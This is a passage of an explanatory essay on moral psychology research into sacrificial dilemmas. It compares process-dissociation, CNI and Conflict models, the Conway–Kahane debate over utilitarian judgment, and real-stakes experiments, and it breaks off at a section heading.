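*No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025) reports an average U of 0.19 and an average D of 0.47. This U means that participants rejected harm 19 percentage points more often when the benefit was small than when it was large.

Individual scores are imprecise. With ten pairs, changing one answer moves U by 0.1. If Anna's underlying probabilities of rejecting harm are 90% and 50%, and each answer is independent of the others, her U would often be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.6 by chance. Averages over a few hundred people vary much less, so the method is better suited to comparing groups than to classifying one person.

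### Moving one score without the other

Conway and Gawronski's first study compared the scores with personality measures. Conway reports in his doctoral thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, that people with more empathic concern, and people who more readily take others' perspectives, scored higher on D but not on U. People who enjoy thinking hard tended to score higher on U. People with a strong moral identity, meaning that being moral is important to how they see themselves, scored higher on both. The usual score did not show this relation with moral identity.

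The other two studies were experiments. In one, a distracting task lowered U but did not change D. In the other, Conway and Gawronski described the harm more vividly to increase empathy with the victim, which raised D but did not change U. These results would look alike on the usual score, because lower U and higher D both mean that people accept the harm less often. Responses to the congruent dilemmas were needed to show that distraction made people less responsive to the benefit, while the vivid descriptions made them more opposed to the harm.

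The distraction result is the less secure of the two. In three later studies by Białek and De Neys, a harder memory task did not make people less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. Conway himself now says that experiments with distraction and time pressure replicate less reliably than comparisons between people.

More recent work supports the claim that D can change without U changing. In four studies totaling 1,116 participants, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues varied the character of the victim. In the firefighter story, for example, some participants read that the victim had started the fire for fun. D was lower for guilty victims than for innocent ones, but U was not. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* reports that in the second study, D differed by 0.84 standard deviations, a large difference, while U differed by 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

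This result also makes a low D harder to interpret. People who would let an arsonist die more readily than a bystander are not indifferent to harm in general. They may think the arsonist has less claim to protection. That is a moral view, and an impartial maximiser would reject it unless sparing the innocent led to better results. A low D across many stories with innocent victims is better evidence of indifference.

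### Why callous people accept more often

In the model, the probability that someone accepts the sacrifice in an incongruent dilemma is 1 − (1 − U) × D. This probability rises if U rises or D falls, so a link between psychopathy and acceptance could come from either score, and the usual method cannot distinguish between them.

Conway investigated this with Bartels and Pizarro, who had reported the link in 2011. As before, people who scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and meaninglessness accepted the sacrifice more often. Conway reports that this was because they scored lower on D, not because they scored higher on U. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) reports the same for antisocial traits. In a later summary of this research, Conway adds that people with such traits also score lower on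 U, though the difference is smaller than for D.

The invented figures below show how people who are less sensitive to outcomes can choose the better outcome more often.

| | U | D | Accepts harm that saves lives | Accepts harm for little benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.40 | 0.80 | 52% | 12% |
| Callous person | 0.30 | 0.50 | 65% | 35% |
| Conscientious person | 0.50 | 0.96 | 52% | 2% |

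The callous person cares less than average about whether the killing does any good, but also objects to it much less, and the second difference outweighs the first. In a study that used only life-saving sacrifices, this person would therefore appear more "utilitarian" than average. The average person and the conscientious one would look the same, although the conscientious person scores higher on both U and D.

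The scores do not establish Conway's claim that people high in psychopathy leap at the chance to cause harm for the flimsiest reason. The callous person in the table still refuses about two thirds of the killings that achieve little. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern, since anyone who answers at random will get a U of about 0 and a D of about 0.5. If people high in psychopathy take less care over questionnaires, they may seem more indifferent to outcomes than they are.

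### The reply to Kahane's group

In 2018, Conway and colleagues, including Greene, responded directly to the claim that acceptance does not reflect impartial concern. Studies 1a and 1b were about philosophers, while Studies 2 to 6 returned to the findings of Kahane's group with ordinary participants. When Conway and colleagues scored the dilemmas in the usual way, they replicated many of those findings. When they used process dissociation, they found that the unflattering traits were associated with low D and not with high U.

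Conway, Dawtry and colleagues summarise these and later results. Psychopathy, egoism and tolerance of unethical conduct go with lower scores on both U and D. Moral identity, sensitivity to ethical principles and rejection of "sin stocks" (shares in businesses such as tobacco companies) go with higher scores on both. Kahane's group had found that people who accept the sacrifice are more lenient about dishonest business, and considered whether a utilitarian's relaxed attitude to conventional rules might explain this. If so, more lenient people should have higher U scores, but they have lower ones.

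Conway and colleagues conclude that acceptance partly reflects a moral concern to minimise harm. The positive evidence for this is the relation between U and traits such as moral identity, but that relation needs careful interpretation. Anna and Ben answer the incongruent dilemmas identically. Their only difference is that Anna more often refuses to kill for a small benefit, which gives her both a higher U and a higher D. In the 2013 study, people with a strong moral identity also scored higher on both, while the usual score showed no clear relation to moral identity. They may therefore have differed from other people only in refusing more often to do harm for little benefit, which nearly every moral outlook recommends.

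The formulas also depend on which consideration comes first. In the standard model, outcomes come first, and rejection of harm matters only if they do not settle the answer. If the order is reversed, D is *r*₂ and U is (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₂). Anna and Ben now have the same D, 0.50, and differ only in U, which is 0.80 for her and 0 for him. Both models reproduce their answers exactly, so we cannot tell from those answers which model is right.

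The finding about psychopathy still holds when the order is reversed, since the callous person in the table scores lower than the average person on both U (0.46 against 0.77) and D (0.35 against 0.48). The finding about moral identity holds only in part. If moral identity is unrelated to answers in incongruent dilemmas, then in the reversed model it is related to U but not to D. The relation with U is the one that matters for Conway's reply to Kahane, but his further claim that people who care about morality also object more strongly to sacrificial harm depends on the order he assumes.

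Conway interprets high scores on both as a sign that a person feels a genuine dilemma. He asks whether you would want an overwhelmed hospital's administrator to be someone torn between two moral impulses or someone largely indifferent to both, even if they made the same decision. Neither version of the model represents this conflict, however. Dale Cohen and Minjung Ahn objected that, once a process is active in the model, it determines the answer without error. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, develop this objection and propose a model in which people can notice a conflict and either resolve it or fail to. Their participants can also skip a dilemma if they cannot decide, so indecision no longer has to be recorded as a yes or a no.

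### What philosophers answer

Philosophers who accept utilitarianism answer the dilemmas differently from other philosophers, so the dilemmas do have something to do with the theory. Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel questioned 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, and Conway and colleagues published the results in 2018. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge acts by their results. They endorsed the sacrifice more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of ethics. Conway also cites two studies by Nick Byrd (2022), in which philosophers who favoured consequentialism over deontology were more likely to say they would pull the switch in the trolley problem.

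Other people who accept the sacrifice need not be utilitarians. Suppose that 4 people in 100 are committed utilitarians and all of them accept, while half of the other 96 accept for various reasons. Then only 4 of the 52 people who accept are utilitarians. Conway calls the inference from philosophers to everyone else a non sequitur, and compares it to assuming that everyone who lives in a house chose it for the same reason as one famous homeowner.

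Philosophers may also answer for different reasons than other people. A consequentialist knows what the theory implies about Footbridge and may say yes to be consistent, even while feeling that the push is horrible. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, moral philosophers who endorsed instrumental harm also tended to endorse impartial beneficence, but the two views hardly went together among ordinary people. This suggests that philosophers who accept a sacrifice often do so as part of a larger outlook that most other people who accept it do not share.

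But the difference may be smaller than it looks. Byrd, commenting on Conway's essay, doubts that even philosophers reason mainly from principles. He expects them to start with intuitions about cases and then construct principles that fit. Someone who never much minded the push might become a consequentialist partly for that reason. The survey results show only that theory and verdict go together, so they cannot rule this out. Byrd also points out that researchers have little evidence of what people are thinking while they answer, and suggests analysing what people say when they think aloud or discuss dilemmas with others.

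### How much concern does U show?

Part of the dispute is about what "utilitarian judgment" means. Conway and colleagues distinguish five levels of it and say that they have long used the term for any judgment that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. On this definition, someone who accepts the sacrifice out of callousness still makes a utilitarian judgment. Kahane's group reserves the term for judgments that come from impartial concern. Each side can define the term as it likes, but the title of the 2018 paper claims that these judgments "reflect concern for the greater good". That is a claim about motives, so only the evidence about U can support it, not a definition that ignores motives.

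The table shows the scores of five imagined people who always follow their principles or inclinations. The moderate deontologist thinks saving several lives justifies each of the harms in the stories, but that smaller benefits do not. The egoist has nothing at stake and gives the rule against harm no weight.

| | Rejects harm for little benefit | Rejects harm that saves lives | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
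| Impartial maximiser | Always | Never | 1 | No value |
| Moderate deontologist | Always | Never | 1 | No value |
| Egoist | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Absolutist about harm | Always | Always | 0 | 1 |
| Person averse to acting | Always | Always | 0 | 1 |

D is undefined in the first two rows because its formula would divide by zero. The maximiser and the egoist get the same result on the usual score, but process dissociation puts them at opposite ends of U. It still doesn't separate the maximiser from the moderate deontologist. A high U shows that someone distinguishes between a large benefit and a small one when deciding whether to harm a person. People who follow commonsense morality also make that distinction, and they need not believe that everyone's welfare counts equally or that one must always bring about the best result.

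Everett and Kahane support this objection with evidence that people with a high U are no more likely to think that we are obliged to maximise the good. They argue that U therefore measures only a qualified kind of utilitarianism. In his reply to Conway, Kahane adds that U's relation to careful thinking does not answer the objection. It takes little effort to see that five is more than one, so the effort presumably goes into overcoming a strong reaction against the killing. A person might need the same kind of effort to suppress an urge to help and walk away from a train wreck.

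Conway reports in his thesis that U and D correlated with different kinds of prosociality, or readiness to help others. This suggests that U has some connection with concern for others outside the dilemmas, but being helpful in some way falls well short of impartial concern for strangers.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer set out what each side of the dispute should expect. If sensitivity to outcomes comes from a general concern for the greater good, it should correlate with identification with all humanity and a greater readiness for self-sacrifice. If it comes from antisocial motives, it should correlate with psychopathy and egoism. They also consider a restricted concern, a real moral wish to minimise harm in the case at hand that does not extend to general altruism. Sensitivity to outcomes should then correlate with lower psychopathy and egoism, but not with identification with humanity or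 readiness for self-sacrifice.

The process-dissociation results are strong evidence against the antisocial explanation of U, because psychopathy and egoism are associated with lower U. Together with Everett and Kahane's objection, these results best fit a restricted concern for outcomes. Both groups could then be largely right about their own findings. Many people who accept the sacrifice want to save more lives, as Conway maintains, but this is weak evidence of whether they would give up their own money for strangers, as Kahane maintains.

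Conway has also become more cautious about what the scores measure. In his thesis, he says that D measures emotional reactions to harm and U measures reasoning about outcomes. Conway, Dawtry and colleagues say that the scores describe patterns of response, each of which may result from a combination of processes, and that they do not reveal philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. They call the names "utilitarian" and "deontological" suboptimal and keep them only for consistency with earlier work. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests plainer names, "outcome-maximization" and "harm rejection" tendencies.

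Even the label "harm rejection" may be too strong, because in all these stories the harmful choice is to act and the harmless one is to do nothing. An absolutist, who believes that harming people is always wrong, and a person who simply dislikes intervening therefore both get a D of 1. To tell them apart, researchers need dilemmas in which people must act to follow the rule against harm.

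## Can norms be separated from a preference for doing nothing?

In standard sacrificial dilemmas, refusing to sacrifice someone means doing nothing, so respect for a norm and a dislike of intervening lead to the same answer. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues added dilemmas in which the norm requires people to act. Their CNI model estimates three things from people's answers: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

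### Four versions of one dilemma

Baron and Goodwin quote one of Gawronski's dilemmas in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020). You direct a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student volunteer has caught a rare and very contagious virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a medication, but she has an immune deficiency and the side effects will kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes nothing worse than stomach cramps in the other.

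The norm against killing forbids you to give her the medication, and the norm of saving lives requires you to send her home. In the model, the better outcome determines a person's answer with probability C. Otherwise, the norm determines the answer with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Suppose that C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5. Out of 100 answers, the outcome determines 30. The norm determines 40% of the other 70, which is 28. In half of the remaining 42, which is 21, the person does nothing. The table shows the total number of answers that lead to inaction in each version.

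| Version | The better outcome favours | The norm favours | Share who do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medication kills her and stops a deadly virus | Acting | Doing nothing | 28 + 21 = 49% |
| The medication kills her and prevents stomach cramps | Doing nothing | Doing nothing | 30 + 28 + 21 = 79% |
| Sending her home saves her and may spread stomach cramps | Acting | Acting | 21% |
| Sending her home saves her and may spread a deadly virus | Doing nothing | Acting | 30 + 21 = 51% |

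The top and bottom rows are incongruent dilemmas, and the top row is the usual kind of sacrificial dilemma. Researchers estimate the three numbers by working backwards from real answers. The difference between the first two rows gives C (79 − 49 = 30 points), as does the difference between the last two (51 − 21). The first and third rows differ by 28 points, which is 40% of the 70 answers the outcome did not determine, so N is 0.4. Real answers seldom fit the model exactly, so a computer finds the values that fit best.

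A person who never acts has an I of 1 and a C and N of 0. A person who always follows the norm has an N of 1. Process dissociation gives both the same D because it uses only the first two rows. If the CNI model is right, U equals C, but D equals N + (1 − N) × I, which is 0.7 in this example. A high D can therefore come from respect for norms, reluctance to act, or both.

### What the three scores revealed

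In Gawronski's 2017 experiments, women were more sensitive to moral norms than men, but no less sensitive to consequences. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to both norms and consequences, and had a weaker preference for doing nothing. This agrees with the process-dissociation results, and also shows that these people are more willing to act whether or not acting causes harm.

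The experiments also varied the question. Participants asked whether they would perform the act themselves had a lower N and a higher I than those asked whether it was acceptable. In a standard dilemma, a lower N reduces refusals and a higher I increases them. If N fell from 0.4 to 0.2 in the example and I rose from 0.5 to 0.625, the share of people refusing the sacrifice would stay at 49%. A researcher who used only the standard dilemma would conclude that the wording made no difference.

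In the 2017 experiment, a distracting task raised I (the preference for inaction) and had no clear effect on C (sensitivity to consequences). In Conway and Gawronski's 2013 experiment, distraction instead lowered U (the utilitarian inclination) and left D (the deontological inclination) unchanged. The CNI model cannot explain this difference by saying that D mixes norms with inaction, because a higher I should then have raised D. Baron and Goodwin add that the 2017 effect came largely from a single dilemma. It is still unclear which part of people's judgment distraction affects.

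A later result is harder to reconcile with the dual-process model. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer cite a 2023 study in which Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked some participants to think about the reasons for their judgments and others to answer intuitively. Thinking about reasons raised N and left C unchanged. If deliberation mainly helps people compare outcomes, it should have raised C. Greene could reply that people who look for reasons tend to look for principles they can state, which is different from weighing harms and benefits. But he would then have to say which kinds of deliberation lead people to accept the sacrifice.

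### Is reluctance to act a moral rule?

Baron and Goodwin object to treating a preference for inaction as separate from deontological judgment. Many deontological rules, such as "first, do no harm," prohibit actions. Someone who followed that rule strictly would not give the student the medication. They might also leave her in quarantine, because moving her could infect other people. If so, they would do nothing in all four versions, and the model would give them an N of 0 even though they had followed a moral rule every time.

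Gawronski and colleagues replied that a preference for inaction can be deontological but still differs, as a pattern of response, from following norms that sometimes require action. Their experiment on the wording of the question supports this, since it moved N and I in opposite directions. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, accept that the word "deontological" can reasonably be reserved for specifically moral rules. They prefer a wider definition because they want to explain why people choose options with worse results, and any consideration other than the results is relevant to that. Here the two sides disagree more about what to call a reluctance to act than about how people think.

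Research on omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to smaller harm caused by action, gives a better idea of how much this reluctance matters. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would kill half as many children as the disease. Opposition fell sharply when the vaccine would kill only children who were also susceptible to dying of the disease. Vaccinating was still an action, and it caused and prevented as many deaths as before, so a simple preference for inaction cannot explain most of the original opposition. People seem to object mainly to causing a death that would not otherwise have happened.

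Edward Royzman and Baron found something similar in 2002. In one of their stories, a missile is heading for an airliner, and a commander can save it either by putting a small plane in the missile's path or by telling the airliner to turn, so that the missile hits a small plane behind it. Participants strongly preferred doing nothing to causing the harm directly, but only slightly preferred it to causing the harm indirectly. Both options require the commander to act, so the difference lies in how his action leads to the death.

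Baron and his colleagues have also used dilemmas with no option of doing nothing. In one, a witness at an insider-trading trial knows the defendant is innocent, but also knows that his truthful testimony will get the man convicted. He can keep his oath and testify, or break the law and stay silent. People who favoured testifying also tended to refuse the sacrifice in standard dilemmas. Some people therefore seem attached to rules even when following them requires action and sympathy favours breaking them. Baron and Goodwin conclude that a preference for inaction probably explains a small part of refusals.

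### Answers that go against both the norm and the outcome

The second and third rows of the table show congruent dilemmas, in which the norm and the better outcome favour the same choice. Baron and Goodwin call an answer "perverse" if it goes against both, such as giving the student a fatal medication to spare other people stomach cramps. In the first of Gawronski's 2017 studies, 29% of answers were perverse when the norm and the outcome both favoured inaction, and 32% when both favoured acting.

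The model can estimate I only if some people give perverse answers. In the model, these answers come only from people whose choice neither the outcome nor the norm determines, and I affects only that group's answers. If nobody gave a perverse answer, the group would be empty. Baron and Goodwin suspect that most perverse answers come from people who understand the story differently from the researchers. For example, a reader who thinks quarantine would contain the virus sees no reason to give the medication in any version.

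Baron and Goodwin tested this with 100 members of an internet panel, who answered two of Gawronski's dilemmas and three new ones. One of Gawronski's dilemmas was about paying a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas had threatened to behead. Participants said what the person in the story should do, which option had the better outcome, and whether a moral rule favoured either option. Baron and Goodwin then counted perverse answers in two ways, first using their own classification of the norms and outcomes and then using each participant's.

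| Congruent dilemma | Perverse answers, by the researchers' classification | Perverse answers, by the participants' own |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom, both favour inaction | 26% | 7% |
| Ransom, both favour acting | 32% | 4% |
| Virus, both favour inaction | 26% | 7% |
| Virus, both favour acting | 40% | 9% |
| Three new dilemmas | 2% to 23% | 1% to 5% |

Some participants' comments show real disagreement with the intended reading. One participant would have flown in specialists from the student's home country, and another thought that nobody should ever pay a ransom. A second experiment, with another 100 people, again found few perverse answers when participants classified the dilemmas themselves.

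However, the participants' own classifications are not a neutral standard, because participants gave them after choosing an answer, and Baron and Goodwin found signs that they adjusted the classifications to fit. In the second experiment's incongruent dilemmas, the norm and the outcome were meant to favour opposite answers, but participants tended to say that both favoured the same one. Someone who answers carelessly and then looks for a justification would also appear to have understood the story differently. People who answered faster gave more perverse answers in both experiments, and Baron and Goodwin concluded from the second that carelessness was probably the main cause. Either explanation is a problem for the model, because neither misreading nor carelessness is a general preference for acting or not acting.

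### Whose norms count?

Gawronski and colleagues rejected the use of participants' own classifications. They take N to describe how answers differ between dilemmas where a norm forbids an act and dilemmas where a norm requires one. People don't have to think consciously about norms, they argue, since an emotional reaction to harm could produce the same answers. They consider the dilemmas valid if people respond as if they shared the researchers' understanding of the norms. In that case N should be above zero and the model should fit the answers, and both were true in nearly all their studies. When they checked each dilemma separately, the ransom dilemma failed. They advised researchers to drop it and found that their main results hardly changed without it.

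This defence is effective against the demand that participants be able to name the norms, since that would exclude many people who follow a rule but can't state it. It is less effective against the charge that the dilemmas are ambiguous. Baron and Goodwin point out that N can be above zero when only a majority understand the dilemmas as intended, and that the minority who don't could still change the results.

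They also show that a good fit does not guarantee correct estimates. Suppose people act in 50% of both kinds of incongruent dilemma, in 10% of congruent dilemmas where norms and consequences both oppose acting, and in 90% where both favour it. The model then gives C = 0.40, N = 0.67 and I = 0.50. Now suppose people take the duty to rescue less seriously, so they act 20 percentage points less often wherever a norm requires action. C remains 0.40, but N falls to 0.33 and I rises to 0.75. The model fits both sets of answers perfectly. Its estimates suggest that people respect norms less and are more reluctant to act in general, but the only change is that they are less willing to act where the norm is a duty to rescue.

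Most people treat duties to rescue as weaker than prohibitions on killing, as Foot argued. In most of Gawronski's dilemmas, people can also fulfil the duty only by overturning someone else's decision. In one, you have to stop another surgeon from killing a patient for his organs. Doing so may offend a colleague, undermine the lines of authority, or mean ignoring someone who knows more than you do. Gawronski and colleagues accept that the two kinds of norm differ in strength, but regard the difference as a finding that N and I can capture. The invented figures show that N and I do capture it in a sense, but a reader who sees only a high I cannot tell whether it reflects a weak duty to rescue or a dislike of acting.

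Baron and Goodwin prefer dilemmas in which the rule does not depend on whether someone acts. In their example, a health provider can give all its members a cancer test that saves 1,000 lives, or give half of them a better test that saves 1,100. Equal treatment favours the first option, while saving more lives favours the second, and either test can be the one already planned. When Baron and Goodwin tried such cases, perverse answers largely disappeared. They could still measure a preference for leaving the plan alone, and how people balanced the rule against the outcome. But they could no longer measure sensitivity to the rule and to the outcome separately, which was why congruent dilemmas were originally added.

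### One number for unequal stakes

Baron and Goodwin also object that the CNI model uses a single C for all four versions of a dilemma and a single N for both kinds of norm. One version sets the student's life against many deaths and another sets it against stomach cramps, so it would be surprising if people were equally likely to decide by the outcome in both. Statisticians call the assumption that a number stays the same across conditions "invariance". Baron and Goodwin say that it is false here, "and not just a little false". Other researchers have since tested this objection.

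Yes-or-no answers cannot easily settle the matter because the four versions produce only four percentages, from which researchers can estimate at most four numbers. Allowing a different C for each version and a different N for each kind of norm would require seven, including I. In 2024, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer addressed this by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Each version then produces two independent percentages, such as the share who act and the share who skip, for a total of eight. This is enough to estimate the eight numbers in their CNIS model, which are four values of C, two of N, one of I and one for the tendency to skip (S).

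Matching the average answers is weak evidence for a model that has as many parameters as there are percentages to fit. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore compared models by how well each should predict new answers, a test that penalizes needless complexity. The version with separate values of C and N did better in 2024 and again in their 2026 experiments. Researchers who report that a group has a higher N may therefore be averaging over two kinds of norm that people respond to differently.

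The 2026 experiments also used rewritten dilemmas, in which an assistant has already arranged the harmful act, believing that you want it, so you can reverse the arrangement without overruling a colleague or a superior. People gave fewer perverse answers to these dilemmas than participants did in published CNI studies, which supports Baron and Goodwin's suspicion that the wording of the original dilemmas partly caused such answers.

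### Noticing a conflict and failing to resolve it

Like process dissociation, the CNI model cannot represent a person who feels torn. It also implies that people are undecided equally often in congruent and incongruent dilemmas (42% of the time in the example with the student).

The 2026 Conflict model changes this for incongruent dilemmas. A person notices the conflict with probability Con and resolves it with probability Res. If they resolve it, they answer according to the outcome with probability C / (C + N), and otherwise according to the norm. With a C of 0.3 and an N of 0.4, they would follow the outcome 43% of the time. A person who notices the conflict but cannot resolve it skips the dilemma. Although both models had 14 adjustable parameters, the Conflict model predicted answers better than the CNIS model did.

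One of the experiments, with 1,013 participants, tested whether these numbers measure what their names suggest. Some participants read that people typically skip at most 10% of the time when they are undecided, and others read that they skip at least 25% of the time. The higher figure raised the share of skipped incongruent dilemmas from 2% to 13%. It also lowered Res, as predicted, and had no clear effect on C, N or I. Participants who said they felt much more torn in incongruent dilemmas than in congruent ones tended to have a higher Con. The correlation was modest in the group encouraged to skip (0.34) and weak in the other (0.13), so Con is a rough guide to how much conflict a particular person feels.

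Another experiment, with 605 participants, offered the skip option to only half. Those with the option skipped incongruent dilemmas more often than congruent ones, took longer to do so, and usually felt more torn than confident when they did. People who had to choose were less sure of their answers. The CNI model failed to reproduce the average yes-or-no answers, although it was designed for that format. The Conflict model reproduced the average answers of the group that could skip, but was less accurate about how much answers varied. The two models were tested on different sets of answers, so their results can't be compared directly. The experiment does show that people who must answer yes or no sometimes give an answer they hardly believe in.

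### Four moral outlooks

The largest part of the 2026 work concerns why people accept the sacrifice. In the experiment, 787 people completed both of two sessions held a week apart. In each session they judged 12 stories in which one death would save five people or bring only a trivial benefit. The death was a means in one session and a side effect in the other.

Participants then read the answers of two invented people who had done the same task and who disagreed and criticised each other. They said whether each criticism was convincing and which of the two should have their work approved. All the participants worked on a website where people are paid only if their work is approved, so they were used to taking approval seriously. In the second session they also judged a disagreement about whether giving something up to help strangers is a duty or merely permissible. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer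 then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and found that four groups fitted best.

| Group, with the researchers' name for it | Share | View of the sacrifice | Preferred choice when they could also give their own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse ("Deontology") | 54% | Wrong as a means and as a side effect | Do nothing |
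| Always accept ("Utilitarianism") | 22% | Right as a means and as a side effect | Sacrifice the stranger |
| "Double Effect" | 10% | Wrong as a means, right as a side effect | Sacrifice the stranger |
| "Altruism" | 14% | No strong leaning | Sacrifice themselves |

The last column comes from a version of Switch in which the respondent could save the five by dying in the stranger's place. The "Altruism" group was also the only one to hold that helping strangers at one's own expense is a duty. An impartial maximiser would accept both this duty and the sacrifice, but no group did. The method finds only the main patterns, so a few participants may still have been impartial maximisers.

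The "Double Effect" group was small, but people in all four groups responded differently when the death was a means rather than a side effect. Among those who always accepted and those who always refused, N was higher and C was lower when the death was a means. This fits the earlier finding that people apply the distinction more often than they can state it. In the stories, the victim "will die" when the death was a means and "will highly likely die" when it was a side effect, so the victim's slightly better odds in the second case could explain part of the difference. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer estimate that these odds improve the expected result by at most a tenth of a life, which is unlikely to change many people's minds when four lives are at stake.

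To study motives, the researchers related each person's scores to measures of psychopathy, egoism, empathy, identification with all humanity, and willingness to put distant strangers before oneself. In the Switch case with the option of self-sacrifice, people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to sacrifice the stranger. People who had more empathy or identified more with humanity were more likely to sacrifice themselves. The link with psychopathic traits that Bartels and Pizarro reported in 2011 thus appeared again when the researchers looked at a single choice.

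Within the group that always accepted, people with more psychopathic traits had lower C and N scores. So did people who believed that morality requires selfishness, and this belief also went with lower scores on both among those who always refused. These results count against antisocial motives as the source of a high C, but identification with all humanity did not reliably predict C in any group. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer therefore favour interpreting C as the same restricted concern for outcomes that the process-dissociation results suggested.

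The evidence against antisocial motives is stronger than the evidence against wider concern. The statistical model compared people within each group while holding the other traits constant, and two of the groups had only about 100 members, so it could easily have missed a weak link with identification with humanity. Participants who always accepted the sacrifice also showed a small sign of wider concern. When rating stories about choosing one's own comfort or family over the urgent needs of strangers, they condemned that choice more than participants who always refused did.

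As with process dissociation, careless answers could explain part of the link with psychopathy. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer excluded people who had extreme completion times, failed two simple comprehension questions, or admitted to not taking part seriously at all. These checks would catch the worst cases but not someone who skimmed a story and missed whether the sacrifice would save five lives or bring a trivial benefit.

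## Do answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what people do?

The scores for outcomes, norms and inaction all come from responses to imaginary dilemmas. The money and self-sacrifice in the second study of *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* were imaginary too. Someone who accepts the sacrifice in a hypothetical dilemma might be unable to carry it out, and someone who refuses might act when faced with real victims. A few researchers have therefore built dilemmas in which choices have real consequences, or seem to.

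### One mouse or five

For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 208 students an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas and measures of psychopathy, empathic concern, perspective taking, moral identity, enjoyment of thinking and empathy with animals. One or two weeks later, 192 of the students came one at a time to a laboratory, where they saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that a very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students from the same pool only read about this situation and said whether they would press the button.

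In the laboratory, 84% pressed it, while 66% of those who read about the choice said they would. People therefore refused about half as often in the real version (16%) as in the imagined one (34%).

Questionnaire answers were a poor predictor of who pressed the button. Among the readers, each extra point of acceptance on the five-point scale for the ten dilemmas roughly doubled the odds of choosing to shock the single mouse (odds ratio 2.14). In the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either. Psychopathy correlated with acceptance on the questionnaire (0.24), as it usually does, but not with pressing the button.

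Students who had been more accepting of sacrificial harm in the ten hypothetical dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. The dilemmas evidently measured something relevant to the laboratory choice, even if it did not determine what students did.

Bostyn and colleagues' result counts against the idea that people accept sacrificial harm mainly because they are callous, but it cannot distinguish an impartial maximiser from someone whose rules allow exceptions. The button redirects an existing threat, as in Switch, and the harm is a shock and not a death, so many people whose moral rules forbid pushing a man off a bridge would see nothing wrong with pressing it. Bostyn and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the students who pressed it did so out of genuine concern for the greater good. They base this on the lack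 of a link with psychopathy and the rise in acceptance when the mice were real, but only about 30 students refused, which left little variation for psychopathy to explain.

They also think the result fits poorly with the dual-process model, since a real dilemma should arouse more emotion and so produce more refusals. Greene could answer that five frightened mice arouse emotion too, and that pressing a button is the kind of act that barely triggers an emotional reaction against doing harm.

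### Was there really a gap between paper and practice?

The most damaging statistical point in the paper's four published commentaries is that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the links differ. Evans and Brandt (2019) made this point, tested the difference directly, and found that it was not significant. Calculated from the reported test, the plausible range for the laboratory odds ratio is about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the readers' figure of 2.14.

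Bostyn (2019), writing with Arne Roets, accepted the point but replied that the study had been far too small for such a test. They still think a weaker link with real behaviour is the best guess, but admit that the data do not settle it. The timing also differed. The readers answered the mouse question after finishing the ten dilemmas, whereas the laboratory group had at least a week between the two. People tend to be more consistent within one sitting, so the delay could have weakened the laboratory link whether or not the mice were real.

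Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene recalculated the link using the difference between people's ratings of how appropriate it was to make the sacrifice and to refuse. This score came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that the original analysis already included both ratings, and that a difference score cannot distinguish a person who finds both options appropriate from one who finds neither appropriate. Plunkett and Greene also argued more broadly that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal processes within people, for example by comparing Switch with Footbridge, and were never meant to predict who will do what. That is a fair defence of Greene's own experiments, but not of research that uses a person's answers as a measure of that person's morality.

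On average, the students said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come, but they gave this figure after the timer had run out and nothing had happened, so hindsight may have raised it. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also reported strong discomfort, with an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Doubt doesn't change which option is better. If the chance of a real shock is *q*, the expected number of shocked mice is 5*q* if the button isn't pressed and *q* if it is. But doubt does lower the stakes, which makes the "real" dilemma a little more like a hypothetical one.

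Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had studied real-stakes trolley problems several years earlier. They also objected to the deception, which they thought might have made students suspicious. Bostyn and Roets answered that what matters is whether people believe the set-up when they choose, and that actually shocking the mice afterwards would not have changed this. One of the earlier experiments let participants redistribute extra meals for children far away. Bostyn and Roets do not regard this as a choice about inflicting harm, because whatever participants chose, the children ended up with more food than they would have had without the experiment.

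Whether mice can stand in for people is harder to settle by argument. Bostyn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and report that empathy with mice did not alter their main findings. However, many people who would never trade one human being's welfare for another's will readily trade one mouse's for another's, so the obvious remedy was to use human victims.

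### Shocking people

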